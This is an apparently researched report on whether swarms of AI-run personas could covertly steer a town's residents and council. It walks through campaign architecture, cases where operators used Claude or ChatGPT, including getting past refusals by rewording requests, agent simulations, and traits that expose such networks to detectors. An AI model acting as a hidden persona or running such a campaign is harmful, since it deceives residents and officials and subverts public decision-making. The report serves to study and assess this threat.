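# Could coordinated AI agents steer a local community and its government? Mechanisms and evidence

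## The scenario and the steps it depends on

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift opinion or decisions while hiding who is behind it. The best-known ones aimed at national elections, but the same method can be used on smaller targets. A company that wants a rezoning, or a vendor about to lose a county contract, needs perhaps seven officials to agree and a few thousand residents not to object.

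Language models have made the labour for such a campaign cheap. An AI agent is a language model that someone has given tools, such as accounts, email and search, and a goal to pursue over many steps. Several agents that share information or divide the work form a multi-agent system. An AI swarm is a deceptive use of such a system, in which many AI-run personas coordinate for one controller. Each persona is an invented identity with its own name, history and writing style. The controller is the person, company or state whose wishes the campaign serves. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger to whole democracies. This report covers the narrower question of whether one controller, acting through many personas, could make a town's residents and officials do as it wishes. "Officials" here means the members and staff of councils,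 county boards and regional agencies such as air districts, which regulate pollution.

Suppose a developer wants to build a data centre on farmland at the edge of town, and most residents who have heard of the plan dislike it. The developer's agents run two hundred personas. Some chat in the town's online groups about school sports and occasionally about tax revenue. Others write to the planning office as worried or hopeful neighbours. Whether this would work depends on what counts as success and on how much it differs from the pressure councils already face.

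### Ordinary pressure and hidden pressure

In open advocacy, people say who they are and what they want. The 2026 campaigns over data centres were a large example of this kind of coordination, and they were legitimate. *What the data center votes mean for public engagement* (Sanchez, 2026) reports that on 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose to limit development in 40 of them. Of the 38 measures on a September list, 31 had qualified through citizens' petitions.

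Astroturfing presents a sponsored campaign as the spontaneous view of ordinary people. In July 2026 a nonprofit called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted residents of Knox County, Tennessee, asking them to speak up for licence-plate cameras made by Flock. The texts offered to have AI draft an email to officials. One recipient, Ashley Smith, noticed that she would get a draft only if she said she supported the cameras, and wrote her own angry email instead. Sledge (2026) reported in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* that the campaign was a partnership between Flock and the nonprofit. Critics called it astroturf. The group says on its website that it designed and ran the campaign independently and helped residents tell officials about their experiences. The label is debatable because the group asked real residents to write under their own names.

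An influence operation hides who is speaking as well as who is paying. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian outfit, ran Twitter accounts whose operators posed as Americans. An AI swarm uses AI agents instead of human staff. If residents mocked one persona's argument about tax revenue in the morning, the other 199 could drop it by lunchtime, while each kept its own writing style. The categories overlap, since a controller can use a swarm to run an influence operation whose purpose is astroturfing.

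### Four outcomes that people confuse

More residents may come to favour the data centre than would have otherwise. A survey with a proper comparison group could detect this shift.

Residents who oppose the plan may also stop posting or stay home on meeting night, because they think they are outnumbered or because strangers have been abusing them. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to be good at this kind of harassment. Because these residents still oppose the plan, an opinion survey would not detect the change, but a count of meeting attendance might.

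Officials may misread what residents want. For example, a council member who receives 300 emails in favour of a proposal and 40 against might conclude that the town now supports it, even if no resident has changed their mind.

Officials may also decide on a permit or contract differently than they would have without the campaign. This is the outcome the controller wants, and the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe how the council would have voted otherwise.

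Any one of these steps can happen without the others. A council can misjudge public opinion and still refuse a permit because its lawyer advises against granting it. Residents can come to support a project that the council then rejects over water supply. Evidence that chatbots persuade people is therefore evidence about residents' opinions, and on its own it is only weak evidence about how a council will vote. Similarly, a large volume of email to a council doesn't by itself show that residents' opinions or council votes have changed.

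### The chain

To get from two hundred personas to a permit, the developer's campaign has to pass through five steps:

1. Run the personas, keeping each one consistent and keeping platforms from removing them.
2. Reach people who live in the town.
3. Change their opinion, or fake it.
4. Get that opinion, real or fake, in front of officials.
5. Change the decision.

If the campaign had a 70% chance of getting through each of the five steps, and the chances were independent, it would succeed about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The chances are surely not independent, since a controller who is good at one step is probably good at others, and nobody knows whether 70% is right for any step. But because the campaign has to get through every step, an impressive demonstration of one is weak evidence about the whole.

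Real influence efforts do fail at single steps, often because they reach too few people. In the Russian operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues, who recount the case, add that the agency behind it also wanted to spread distrust, so the null result does not settle whether the operation succeeded.

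*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. People must receive a message before they can accept it, but most research on AI persuasion measures acceptance among people whom the experimenters have already shown the message. When Chen and colleagues bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to discuss a policy with a chatbot, the adverts reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks. Only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot, fewer than four per thousand accounts reached. Covert accounts could post in groups people already read, without needing to invite anyone to a chat, so this figure probably understates how many people they could reach. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that flooding social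 media might be cheaper than conversation.

In Knox County, the scenario failed at its last step. The texts went out and the AI drafts were available, but in August the county commission still voted to cancel the Flock contract.

A campaign that fakes public opinion can skip reaching and persuading the public, which is the most expensive part. The developer's personas can write to the council as residents without contacting any actual resident. The controller then aims for synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree. This works only if the messages look genuine to whoever opens them and the council members care what they say. Faked agreement may also change the opinions residents express, if they see an apparent majority and join it or go quiet.

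The shortcut of inventing residents fails when a decision goes to a referendum. As Sanchez points out, election offices register each voter and count each vote once, while a planning department's inbox has no such check. Officials who mistake a fake majority for a real one may later face a recall effort. By early October 2026, the election site Ballotpedia had counted 42 recall efforts against 80 local officials over data-centre projects. Where residents can force a vote, a controller who skipped persuasion may still have to persuade them later.

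### How local bodies decide

Local governing bodies are small, so a few votes can change a decision. In July 2026 the commissioners of Palm Beach County, Florida, rejected the Project Tango data centre by 5 votes to 1. If three commissioners had switched sides, the result would have been reversed.

Few people elect local officials. In the largest American cities that choose their mayors in odd-numbered years, an average of 26.2% of registered voters took part in the most recent contest, against 61.3% in cities that voted on the day of the 2024 presidential election, according to Hajnal and Green (2024), in *Big Cities*. Low turnout can let a small number of votes decide an election. Kansas City, Kansas, elected its mayor in 2025 by a margin of fewer than 2,000 votes, with about one voter in five taking part, according to Axios' *KCK's low voter turnout made for a tight mayoral race* (2025).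 If a thousand of the winner's voters had switched sides, the result would have changed. That is a small number by the standards of national politics, but more than most persuasion campaigns can show they have swayed.

Fewer reporters now cover local communities. According to Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), from Northwestern University's journalism school, about 5,400 newspapers remain in the United States, down 40% from nearly 9,000 in 2004, and 238 counties have no locally based source of news. Startups have replaced some of the lost outlets, with around 300 opening in five years. A county without a local news source has no local reporter to check whether a new residents' group includes any actual residents.

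California's Brown Act and similar laws across the country require elected local bodies to deliberate in public, post their agendas in advance and let residents speak. The views residents submit before a body decides are called public comment. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings from 115 California cities and found that the median meeting had only 12 speakers from the public. About one registered voter in a thousand took part in a given year, and those who did were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own their homes than registered voters as a whole.

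Council members are therefore used to guessing public opinion from a small, skewed sample, and a dozen more commenters would double its size. But a fake persona cannot speak in person, and of the 96 cities in the study that at some point let residents comment live by video or telephone, 61 had gone back to in-person speaking only. This makes a fake campaign more likely to submit written comments or look for real people willing to read its script.

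The voting records complicate the picture further. In these cities 87% of votes were unanimous and only about 1% failed. Land use and zoning had the largest share of close votes, meaning ones where a single switch would have tied or changed the result, and even there they made up just 3.8% of the items discussed. For most business, then, a campaign aimed at the final vote arrives after the matter is settled, and its best chance may lie earlier, in what staff recommend or what reaches the agenda at all. The same numbers are a warning about evidence. If nearly everything passes, a developer who ran a secret campaign and then won approval may well have won it without the campaign. (Every city in the study has more than 30,000 people; smaller towns could behave differently.)

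### Measuring a change of opinion

A persuasion effect is the difference in average opinion between people exposed to persuasion and a comparison group. If 40% of the comparison group favours the data centre, and 45% of a similar group that heard from the personas does, the effect is 5 percentage points.

Researchers often report effects in standard deviations instead. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and dividing effects by it lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. For a yes-or-no question on which a share *p* says yes, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). If *p* is 0.40, the standard deviation is 0.49, so a rise of 0.05 is 0.05 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.10 standard deviations. On a five-point agreement scale with a standard deviation of 1.2, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations would be 0.12 points.

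Shifts on an opinion scale can't be converted into percentage-point changes in support at a fixed rate. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot arguing against a $15 minimum wage moved answers by 0.43 points on a five-point scale, and one arguing for in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants moved them by a similar 0.48. But the share of people taking the chatbot's side rose by 12.5 percentage points on wages and by 20.3 on tuition. That share rises only when people switch to the chatbot's side, so the increase depends on how many were close to switching to begin with.

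The size of the effect also depends on when researchers measure it. In an earlier experiment by the same team, a chatbot's effect on views about immigrants' access to college aid was 0.36 scale points immediately after the conversation and 0.21 five weeks later. Some participants talked to a chatbot that introduced itself as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso. This is hidden persuasion, in which the source conceals its aim or the fact that it is an AI. Researchers measure its effect in the same way.

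These figures describe only people who received the message. If the developer's personas reach a tenth of the town and raise support in that group by 5 percentage points, support across the town rises by half a point, assuming nobody passes the argument on.

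## How coordinated agents run an influence campaign

The developer must first keep two hundred personas consistent and distinct from one another. If one persona, a retired teacher, mentions her grandchildren in March, she can't claim to be childless in May, and she shouldn't share a favourite phrase with the plumber who joined the same group a week later. Troll farms, which pay people to post under false names, relied on their staff for this. A language model can do much of it if software stores what each persona has said.

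### The parts of the system

Published designs work in similar ways. For each persona, the software keeps a written profile and a memory, which is a record of what the account has posted and how others responded. When it is the account's turn, the software gives the model the profile, the memory and the posts the account can currently see. The model picks an action, such as posting, replying, sharing, following someone or staying silent, and the software saves the result for the next turn.

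That loop produces one believable account. To run a campaign, the controller gives all the accounts a shared goal, such as winning approval for the data centre, and usually divides the work among them. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an unusually detailed version of this structure. A manager agent with no public account reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends private guidance to the accounts that post. The campaign has ten phases. At first the agents only study the audience and draft storylines. Later they publish, relay each other's material and join other people's conversations. Near the end, the manager can revise the plan based on the audience's reaction and send the campaign back to an earlier phase.

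### Botnets, troll farms and swarms

Older campaigns mostly relied on simple tricks. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) lists several: accounts post at the same moment, flood a hashtag or share one another's posts in rings, so that a view looks popular and the platform's ranking software promotes it. A botnet, a set of accounts controlled by one program, does this with little effort. But older botnets were poor at conversation, and their repetition made them detectable, because detection software looks for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent.

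Troll-farm staff can argue with people, but they are slow and expensive. In a draft of their paper on AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues blamed the limited reach of Russia's 2016 Twitter operation on human labour, blunt messages and slow revision, and wrote that language models remove those limits. In the version that *Science* published in January 2026, they wrote only that AI can help overcome them. If the Russian accounts failed because most people never saw their posts, cheaper writing alone won't fix that problem for the developer.

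The published definition of a malicious swarm requires many personas with one controller. The agents must also have lasting memories, adapt in real time, need minimal human oversight and be able to work across platforms. Schroeder and colleagues name five advances that make such a swarm possible, and the evidence behind them is uneven.

They write that one adversary "could" run thousands of personas and update all their storylines together. There is some basis for this kind of coordination, since groups of language-model agents have settled on shared conventions in experiments without a central command. The further idea that swarms may grow into loosely governed societies with their own norms is a forecast.

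Agents can also map who talks to whom in a community and tailor their messages to each group. Influence operators already use AI to profile audiences, as the cases below show. There is much less evidence that the tailored personas win people's trust.

People have rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than falsehoods written by humans. Schroeder and colleagues infer from this that a whole network of AI accounts can evade detectors. That inference goes beyond the finding, because the timing of a network's posts or its shared web hosting can expose it even if every sentence sounds natural.

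Self-improvement is mostly a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms may run millions of small experiments, comparing versions of a message and spreading the winners. In the draft they expected human operators to keep steering in the near term, and they noted that a swarm can't improve without measurable feedback. A small town doesn't supply much. At the usual statistical thresholds, showing that one message draws replies from 12% of readers and another from 10% takes about 3,800 readers for each message. A town of 10,000 adults has room for one such test at a time, even if every adult reads the posts. (A controller could run the tests in bigger places and bring the winning messages to town, though they might not suit a dispute about one particular farm.)

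Lastly, agents can keep posting around the clock for years. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that this lasting presence could alter a community's language, symbols and identity, but they cite no campaign that has done so. They present the resulting harms to democracy as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

### Operations that used language models

Most public knowledge of AI-run personas comes from the companies that make the models. They can read the prompts behind a campaign, but they often can't track the material after it leaves their systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an influence-for-hire service that used Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds nine cases from several continents, and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in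 the US* (2026) adds two from China.

The 2026 reports use the six-category Breakout Scale to rate how far material spread. Category One means the material stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider spread.

| Operation | Accounts | What the model did | What people did | Reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence-for-hire service | Over 100 on X and Facebook | Chose when personas liked, shared, commented or ignored; wrote replies | Kept a set of storylines for each client | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts; nothing went viral | Anthropic, 2025 |
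| French advertising agency | About 70 on X, matching 70 fake news sites, and over 250 commenters | Wrote and rewrote articles in about 20 languages | Set up the sites and fixed the article format | Category Two | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 on X | Wrote software to target voters and manage accounts; rewrote news | Supplied voter data, set targets, sold the service | Category Two | Anthropic, 2026 |
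| Network tied to an exiled Iranian opposition group | A cloned Telegram account and several sets of Instagram accounts | Held live conversations; produced posts from stored instructions | Reviewed and approved content | Category Two | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Kenyan political campaign | One Claude account feeding a cluster on X | Turned talking points into batches of 50 posts | Chose topics, arguments and hashtags | Category One | Anthropic, 2026 |
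| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | 29 Claude accounts, all one person's | Invented headlines, stories and image prompts | Wrote the program and set the themes | Category Three | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Campaign tied to the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencers | Wrote briefings, testimony and profiles of targets | Wrote the master plan and paid for the network | Category Three | Anthropic, 2026 |
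| "Data Center Bandwagon" | A cluster on X; no total published | Wrote comments, edited images, helped automate logins | Chose the topics and invented American identities | No meaningful spread | OpenAI, 2026 |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | A cluster on X; no total published | Wrote short comments and drew cartoons | Specified themes and who could appear in them | Category One | OpenAI, 2026 |

In the 2025 service, Claude made decisions that troll-farm staff used to make. It assessed posts by real users and chose how each persona should react, based on the persona's politics and the client's aims. The operator favored long-running contact and moderate opinions over viral posts, an approach that would roughly suit an attempt to steer a town. But Anthropic reports only that the operation "engaged with" tens of thousands of real accounts, which could include people who ignored a persona's reply.

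Of the 2026 cases, the Iranian opposition network came closest to a swarm. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled group. Its members shared an agent platform where each workspace had long-term memory files listing banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. These files let the agent keep producing material without a person directing each session. The members also had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI. The operation had memory, a shared goal and a division of labour, but a committee of people still approved its content.

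The Kenyan campaign was about the price of electricity, which is closer to a council's business. One person asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts that looked like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens, many of them praising a minister for stopping a price rise. The same person also used the template to advertise shops. Anthropic concluded that the posts reached no real people.

The "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign was even more like the developer's case, though its operators argued the other side. They worked in Chinese, probably for a private company with provincial-government clients, and posed as Americans angry that data centres were raising household power bills. They requested comic strips about a regional grid operator's auctions, which set part of the price of electricity, and fake accounts posted the results beside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI, which depends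 on data centres and so has a stake in how people see opposition to them, reports that the campaign doesn't appear to have shifted public opinion. On that evidence, it did not contribute to the American votes against data centres in November 2026.

One part of the Emirati campaign targeted the United Nations Human Rights Council instead of the public. The operator used the identity of a real Sudanese human-rights organisation and had Claude write testimony for two named people to read there, with no mention of the Emirates. In its overview, Anthropic describes the testimony as delivered, but in its detailed account it says it could not confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. A local equivalent would be a resident reading a speech to the town council without knowing, or without admitting, who wrote it.

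OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more familiar kind of front. ChatGPT accounts from Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community that claims to be in Israel. Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026) reports that the operators built a credible-looking organisation, filled it with content and used social media to direct people to it, and that they didn't need a large network of bots.

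### GoLaxy's claims

GoLaxy, a company in Beijing, makes the boldest claims about AI personas. *The GoLaxy Documents*, released by Goldstein and Benson through Vanderbilt University, is an archive of the company's internal papers. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes 399 pages about a system that collects social-media data, builds psychological profiles and uses generative AI to create personas that adapt to whoever they are talking to. The papers list files on 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

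The system sounds a lot like a swarm, but the papers are weak evidence that it works. A New York Times report, reproduced in part by the AI Incident Database, says GoLaxy privately claims it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government. The company denied the newspaper's account. Goldstein and Benson believe GoLaxy has already run campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, according to Defense One (2025), which adds that there is no public confirmation of direct government control. A file on a member of Congress doesn't show that any persona contacted that member. The Record gives no count of active personas and no measure of their reach, but it does report a staff of nearly 1,000, which is large for a supposedly automated operation.

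### How much work people still do

At least one organisation besides GoLaxy also employs many people to run influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from February 2026, describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit status reports. These suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, as part of an effort involving at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the organisation's own machines. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, called the effort "industrialized", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

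An organisation that size may employ hundreds of people because it always has. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), an earlier report with the same title, found that bad actors were fitting AI into their existing routines instead of designing new ones around it. Newer or poorer operators start with fewer people. The Bangladeshi operation was one person using one script to order fabricated news in fixed batches and another to queue videos for YouTube.

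Anthropic has also tested how much of a campaign a model can run alone. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of those tests, reports that the company judged its Mythos Preview model more capable than earlier ones but still in need of substantial human direction for most steps. The model was weak at managing personas and networks and at delivering content in a coordinated way, which a swarm must do in addition to writing the content. Newer models may need less direction. The fully trained version of Mythos Preview refused both test campaigns from the start. A controller would need to get around such refusals, as several of the operators above did by rewording requests, or use a model that doesn't refuse.

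Running the personas looks like one of the easier steps for the developer. Single operators have produced political posts in bulk, and a commercial service has run over a hundred accounts, using a model to choose their reactions. Fake likes and followers are also easy to buy. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, found these services still widely available in its sixth annual test of the major platforms. None of these sources documents two hundred local characters who stayed in conversation with their neighbours for months without anyone noticing. Keeping up such conversations is harder than posting at strangers, because neighbours may ask which street a character lives on.

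### Why measured reach is hard to read

Anthropic reports that most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement. The exceptions came from operators who already had an audience before they used AI. Its highest rating, Category Four, went to a Russian operator in the Central African Republic whose material aired daily on an established radio station. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* relays a similar conclusion from OpenAI's February report that AI speeds up message production, but impact still depends on accounts and distribution.

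These cases are a biased sample. Anthropic often catches campaigns while their operators are still preparing them, before they have had time to find an audience. Companies also can't see prompts sent to models running on other people's computers. Successful operations could therefore be missing from the record, although their absence is not evidence that they exist.

Careless operators are also easier to catch. The French agency's fake newsrooms published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025, and they all used the same web hosting. This fits poorly with the idea of a swarm whose members look independent, but that may only be because the agency was careless.

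The Breakout Scale can also understate a campaign's effect when the target is a town. It measures how far material spreads, so a campaign that persuaded every member of one town's Facebook group could still count as Category One because it stayed in one community on one platform. A low rating is a bad sign for someone trying to swing a national election, but the developer could be satisfied with it if the campaign reached the right community and its members were real.

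### Ten operators among forty users

Simulations let researchers observe how agents coordinate without deceiving anyone. Orlando and colleagues put 50 AI agents on an imitation of X. Ten of them, the operators, had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that the other agents didn't know at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 American election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's views and half against. All 50 agents used the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B.

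The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the operators knew the goal but not who else was working towards it. In the second, they also knew their teammates' names. In the third, they knew the names and met privately every five rounds to review results. Each operator proposed three recommendations, and a separate agent condensed them into five strategies for the group. Each condition had three runs of 50 rounds.

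| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Regular meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to fellow operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to fellow operators | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Share of possible links between operators that existed | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Similarity of operators' posts (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared (1 = identical) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
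| Positive tone of operators' comments to each other | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Original posts carrying the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Ordinary users' re-shares per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary users' comments per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Average size of the chain of shares and replies an operator's post set off | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that telling agents who their teammates are produces nearly as much coordination as having them meet and agree on a strategy. If that is right, a controller needs to set up very little for agents to coordinate. But their appendix describes the teammate prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination", while the main text says that the agents received no such guidelines. So the increase between the first two columns may come partly from the instructions rather than from knowing who the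 teammates are.

Meetings between operators helped the hashtag spread. Ordinary users who already leaned the campaign's way adopted it quickly, over 80% of them after seeing ten or fewer operator posts. Opponents took longer, and were fastest when the operators held meetings. Better coordination increased sharing, but comments from ordinary users hardly changed, and neither did the diversity of the audience, which scored between 0.61 and 0.62 in all three conditions.

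The operators also stood out in ways that detection software checks for. Their posts scored about 0.9 for similarity, compared with a little over 0.6 for ordinary users, and they mostly re-shared each other's posts. The study measured coordination, not concealment, so a controller could presumably make the operators harder to detect by giving up some of the mutual promotion that made the campaign work.

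The small number of runs limits all of these findings. Orlando and colleagues don't test the network measures for significance because three runs per condition are too few. They report very strong significance for the similarity of posts, but their test compares individual pairs of posts, and posts from the same run aren't independent because the agents read and imitate each other. The differences look consistent across runs, but it is unknown how large they would be with another model, another topic or more than ten operators.

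### IO Factory's ten thousand civilians

Olejnik and colleagues, whose team includes three co-authors of the *Science* paper on swarms, ran simulations at a much larger scale. Each run had 10,000 simulated residents, called civilians. In the active version, 1,000 operator accounts and a manager agent ran a campaign. A matching baseline had the same civilians, platform and rules, but no operators or manager. The team ran 13 matched pairs for each of two designs. The campaign's goal was to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects in one design, and to lower trust in public institutions in the other. All the agents used the model Gemma 4 31B.

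Each civilian had a score from 0 to 10 on each opinion. When a civilian came across a post, a language model acting as judge rated whether the post was relevant, which way it pointed, how persuasive it was and how confident the judge felt. A formula then moved the civilian's score:

change = *p* × τ × *u* × *r* × λ × *d* × γ

Here *p* is the judged persuasiveness of the post, τ is the civilian's trust in whoever posted it, *u* is a weight for that civilian, *r* shrinks when the civilian has seen the same post before, λ is the overall rate at which this opinion can change, *d* is the direction and γ is the judge's confidence. In an invented example, if *p* is 0.6, τ is 0.5, γ is 0.8, λ is 0.1 and the remaining terms are 1, the civilian's score rises by 0.024. If seeing the same post again halves *r*, the next rise is 0.012.

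The main result is what the team calls directional lift, which is the change in the civilians' average score during the active run minus the change during the matched baseline. If the average rose by 0.20 with the campaign and by 0.07 without it, the lift would be 0.13. For campaigns meant to lower a score, the team flips the sign.

The campaign shifted opinion by 0.132 points toward eating insects, 0.130 toward trust in Russia and 0.336 toward distrust of institutions. These shifts were small, about 1% to 3% of the scale, but all three were statistically significant across the 13 pairs, a sounder test than one that counts individual posts. Roughly half of the civilians had a recorded interaction with an operator.

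The same lift can come about in different ways. The final lift was almost equal for insects and Russia, but civilians mentioned Russia about three times as often in their own posts. Public institutions came up in 43% of civilians' measured posts, compared with about 4% for Russia and insects combined. The baseline runs have no matching figure, so it is unknown how much of that talk the operators caused. In the institutions runs, 90% of the exposures the system processed moved a civilian's score, compared with about a third or less for the other two topics.

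The software handled one larger run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, a population the size of a small city. That run tested capacity, and the evidence about lift comes from the smaller runs.

### Why simulated audiences can't stand in for residents

In IO Factory, a formula changes civilians' opinion scores, using a scaling factor, λ, that the researchers chose before the run. Doubling λ would double every change in a civilian's score, except near the ends of the scale, even though the agents had written nothing better. The significance test shows that the campaign reliably produced exposures that the formula counted, but it can't show that λ has the right value for human beings or that human opinion follows such a formula at all. Olejnik and colleagues write that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion".

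Orlando and colleagues use language models instead of an opinion formula to decide whether ordinary users share a hashtag. But the users and the operators run on the same model, which may respond unusually favorably to text in its own style. Some people also share a hashtag to mock it, and the researchers point out that sharing isn't the same as believing in the cause.

These simulations also make it far too easy to get attention. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, each agent receives up to 100 recommended posts per round, half of them from accounts it doesn't follow. Real residents mostly ignore political posts from strangers. They also know things that simulated users don't, such as that nobody called Carol has ever taught at the primary school, what the farmland looks like, and whether the developer kept its promises in the next county.

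Orlando and colleagues had one operator for every four ordinary users, and Olejnik and colleagues had one for every ten civilians. The developer's two hundred personas would match the one-to-ten ratio only in a town of 2,000 people. No one in IO Factory's runs tried to stop the campaign, either. Olejnik and colleagues list platform moderation and counter-campaigns among their planned additions.

A simulation could also underestimate how many people a campaign would persuade. IO Factory's formula has no separate term for how many other people seem to agree, so it could miss some of the pressure that an apparent majority puts on real residents. To check this, researchers would have to show the same messages to real people and compare the results. Until then, simulations can help researchers study which designs coordinate better and what traces they leave, but the developer can't rely on them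 to predict how many residents would change their minds.

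## Reaching residents through fake local news and local online groups

In the simulations, the software delivered every post to readers. The developer needs readers in one particular town, and a new account or website starts with none. It could set up what looks like a local newspaper, join the groups where residents already talk, or reply to posts that already have an audience. It could also publish web pages in the hope that chatbots will use them to answer residents' questions. Most of the known attempts were about elections, and many involved no AI.

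### Websites that pose as the local paper

In October 2026 NPR, the American public radio network, reported on 37 linked websites. Ten posed as local news outlets, each on behalf of one candidate for the House of Representatives. The operators are unknown. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, ran 16 stories about a single candidate. Even 16 stories could be a large part of everything written about a candidate in a race that few reporters cover.

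Other networks have known owners. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* identified six sites belonging to One Nation, a political nonprofit that works with the Senate Republicans' main fundraising committee and doesn't have to name its donors. Each site, such as the Alaska Navigator or the Peach State Post, covers a state with an important Senate race in 2026. The Navigator's web address dates from 20 March 2026, but the site carries an article dated January, which makes the site look more established. The Peach State Post copied an entire story from 11Alive, a real news outlet in Atlanta, and presented it as its own.

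Copying real news helps a fake local site avoid factual mistakes. Someone writing from another state can easily get a street name or a school's history wrong, but a local reporter has probably got them right. The site can also surround its few promotional stories with copied ones to look as though it has a newsroom.

One Nation's adverts on Meta's platforms disclosed who had paid for them, but not that the payer also owned the "newspaper". Readers could learn that only from small, faint type at the bottom of the site. The Markup (2026) found no ownership information at all on the California Courier's website, although the Courier's Facebook page promises local news and gives its mission as "transparency". Neither the Courier's writers nor the Lincoln Club, a conservative political group, answered The Markup's questions about the site's origins.

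Democrats have used the method too. Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* (2022) describes at least 51 locally branded sites, including the Mile High Sentinel, that Democratic operatives set up in states with close races. Candidates then cited the sites in their adverts, which made their own attacks on opponents look like journalists' findings. Columbia Journalism Review's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024) covers a similar site that promoted Democrats running for lower offices. Its operators asked for the exemption from campaign-finance rules that news organisations get.

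The developer could use the same circular trick on the planning board. It could publish an article about the data centre's tax revenue on a site it secretly owns, then have a consultant cite it to the board as "local press reports". The article would need to reach only the board's seven members, provided none of them asked who had written it.

Reaching the rest of the town costs money. One Nation spent between $198,900 and $274,640 on Meta adverts for its six sites, an average of roughly $33,000 to $46,000 per site. Metric Media, a large network of local-looking sites, also offers its clients text messages, automated phone calls and printed newspapers, according to Columbia Journalism Review. A printed paper is attractive in a small town because it arrives in the letterboxes of people who would never have searched for it, and no platform can take it down.

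These spending figures don't show how many people read anything. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, adverts drew clicks from about 4.5% of the accounts they reached. If an advert for a fake newspaper did as well and reached all 10,000 adults in a town, it would bring about 450 visits, some lasting a few seconds. An article about a local farm might attract more clicks than an invitation to chat with an AI. But the French agency's 70 fake news sites had plenty of AI-written articles and still had trouble attracting readers.

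### When a chatbot cites the site

A fake local news site can reach residents through a chatbot with web search, even if the site has no regular readers. The chatbot turns a resident's question into a search, reads some of the pages it finds and writes an answer from them, often with links. In about half of NPR's tests, ChatGPT cited the network that included the Kalamazoo Beacon.

The most likely explanation is that little has been published about minor candidates. A question about a famous senator matches thousands of pages from established outlets, so one odd site has little chance of shaping the answer. A question about a little-known House candidate may match only the candidate's own site, a list of election results and a page from the Beacon. Of these, only the Beacon's page looks like independent reporting. The same would be true of a question about a rezoning in a town whose newspaper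 has closed.

Some voters ask chatbots about local elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County who faced dozens of local contests and sent Claude a photograph of her ballot. Companies design chatbots to avoid expressing political opinions, but this gives voters little protection against slanted sources. A chatbot can decline to recommend anyone and still repeat a one-sided account of what a candidate has done.

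The chatbot may also remove clues that would have warned a reader. Someone who visits a fake newspaper's site might notice that the articles have no bylines and that many stories praise the same person. A chatbot's answer presents the claim in the same neutral tone as everything else and links to the site by its respectable-sounding name.

AI chatbots don't reliably favour official sources over others. In 2026 the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that works on elections, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI with common questions about voting, for which the obvious best source is the state's official election website. The systems directed people there less than half the time. A local question, such as whether a data centre will raise water bills, has either no obvious best source or only a long engineering study on the county's website.

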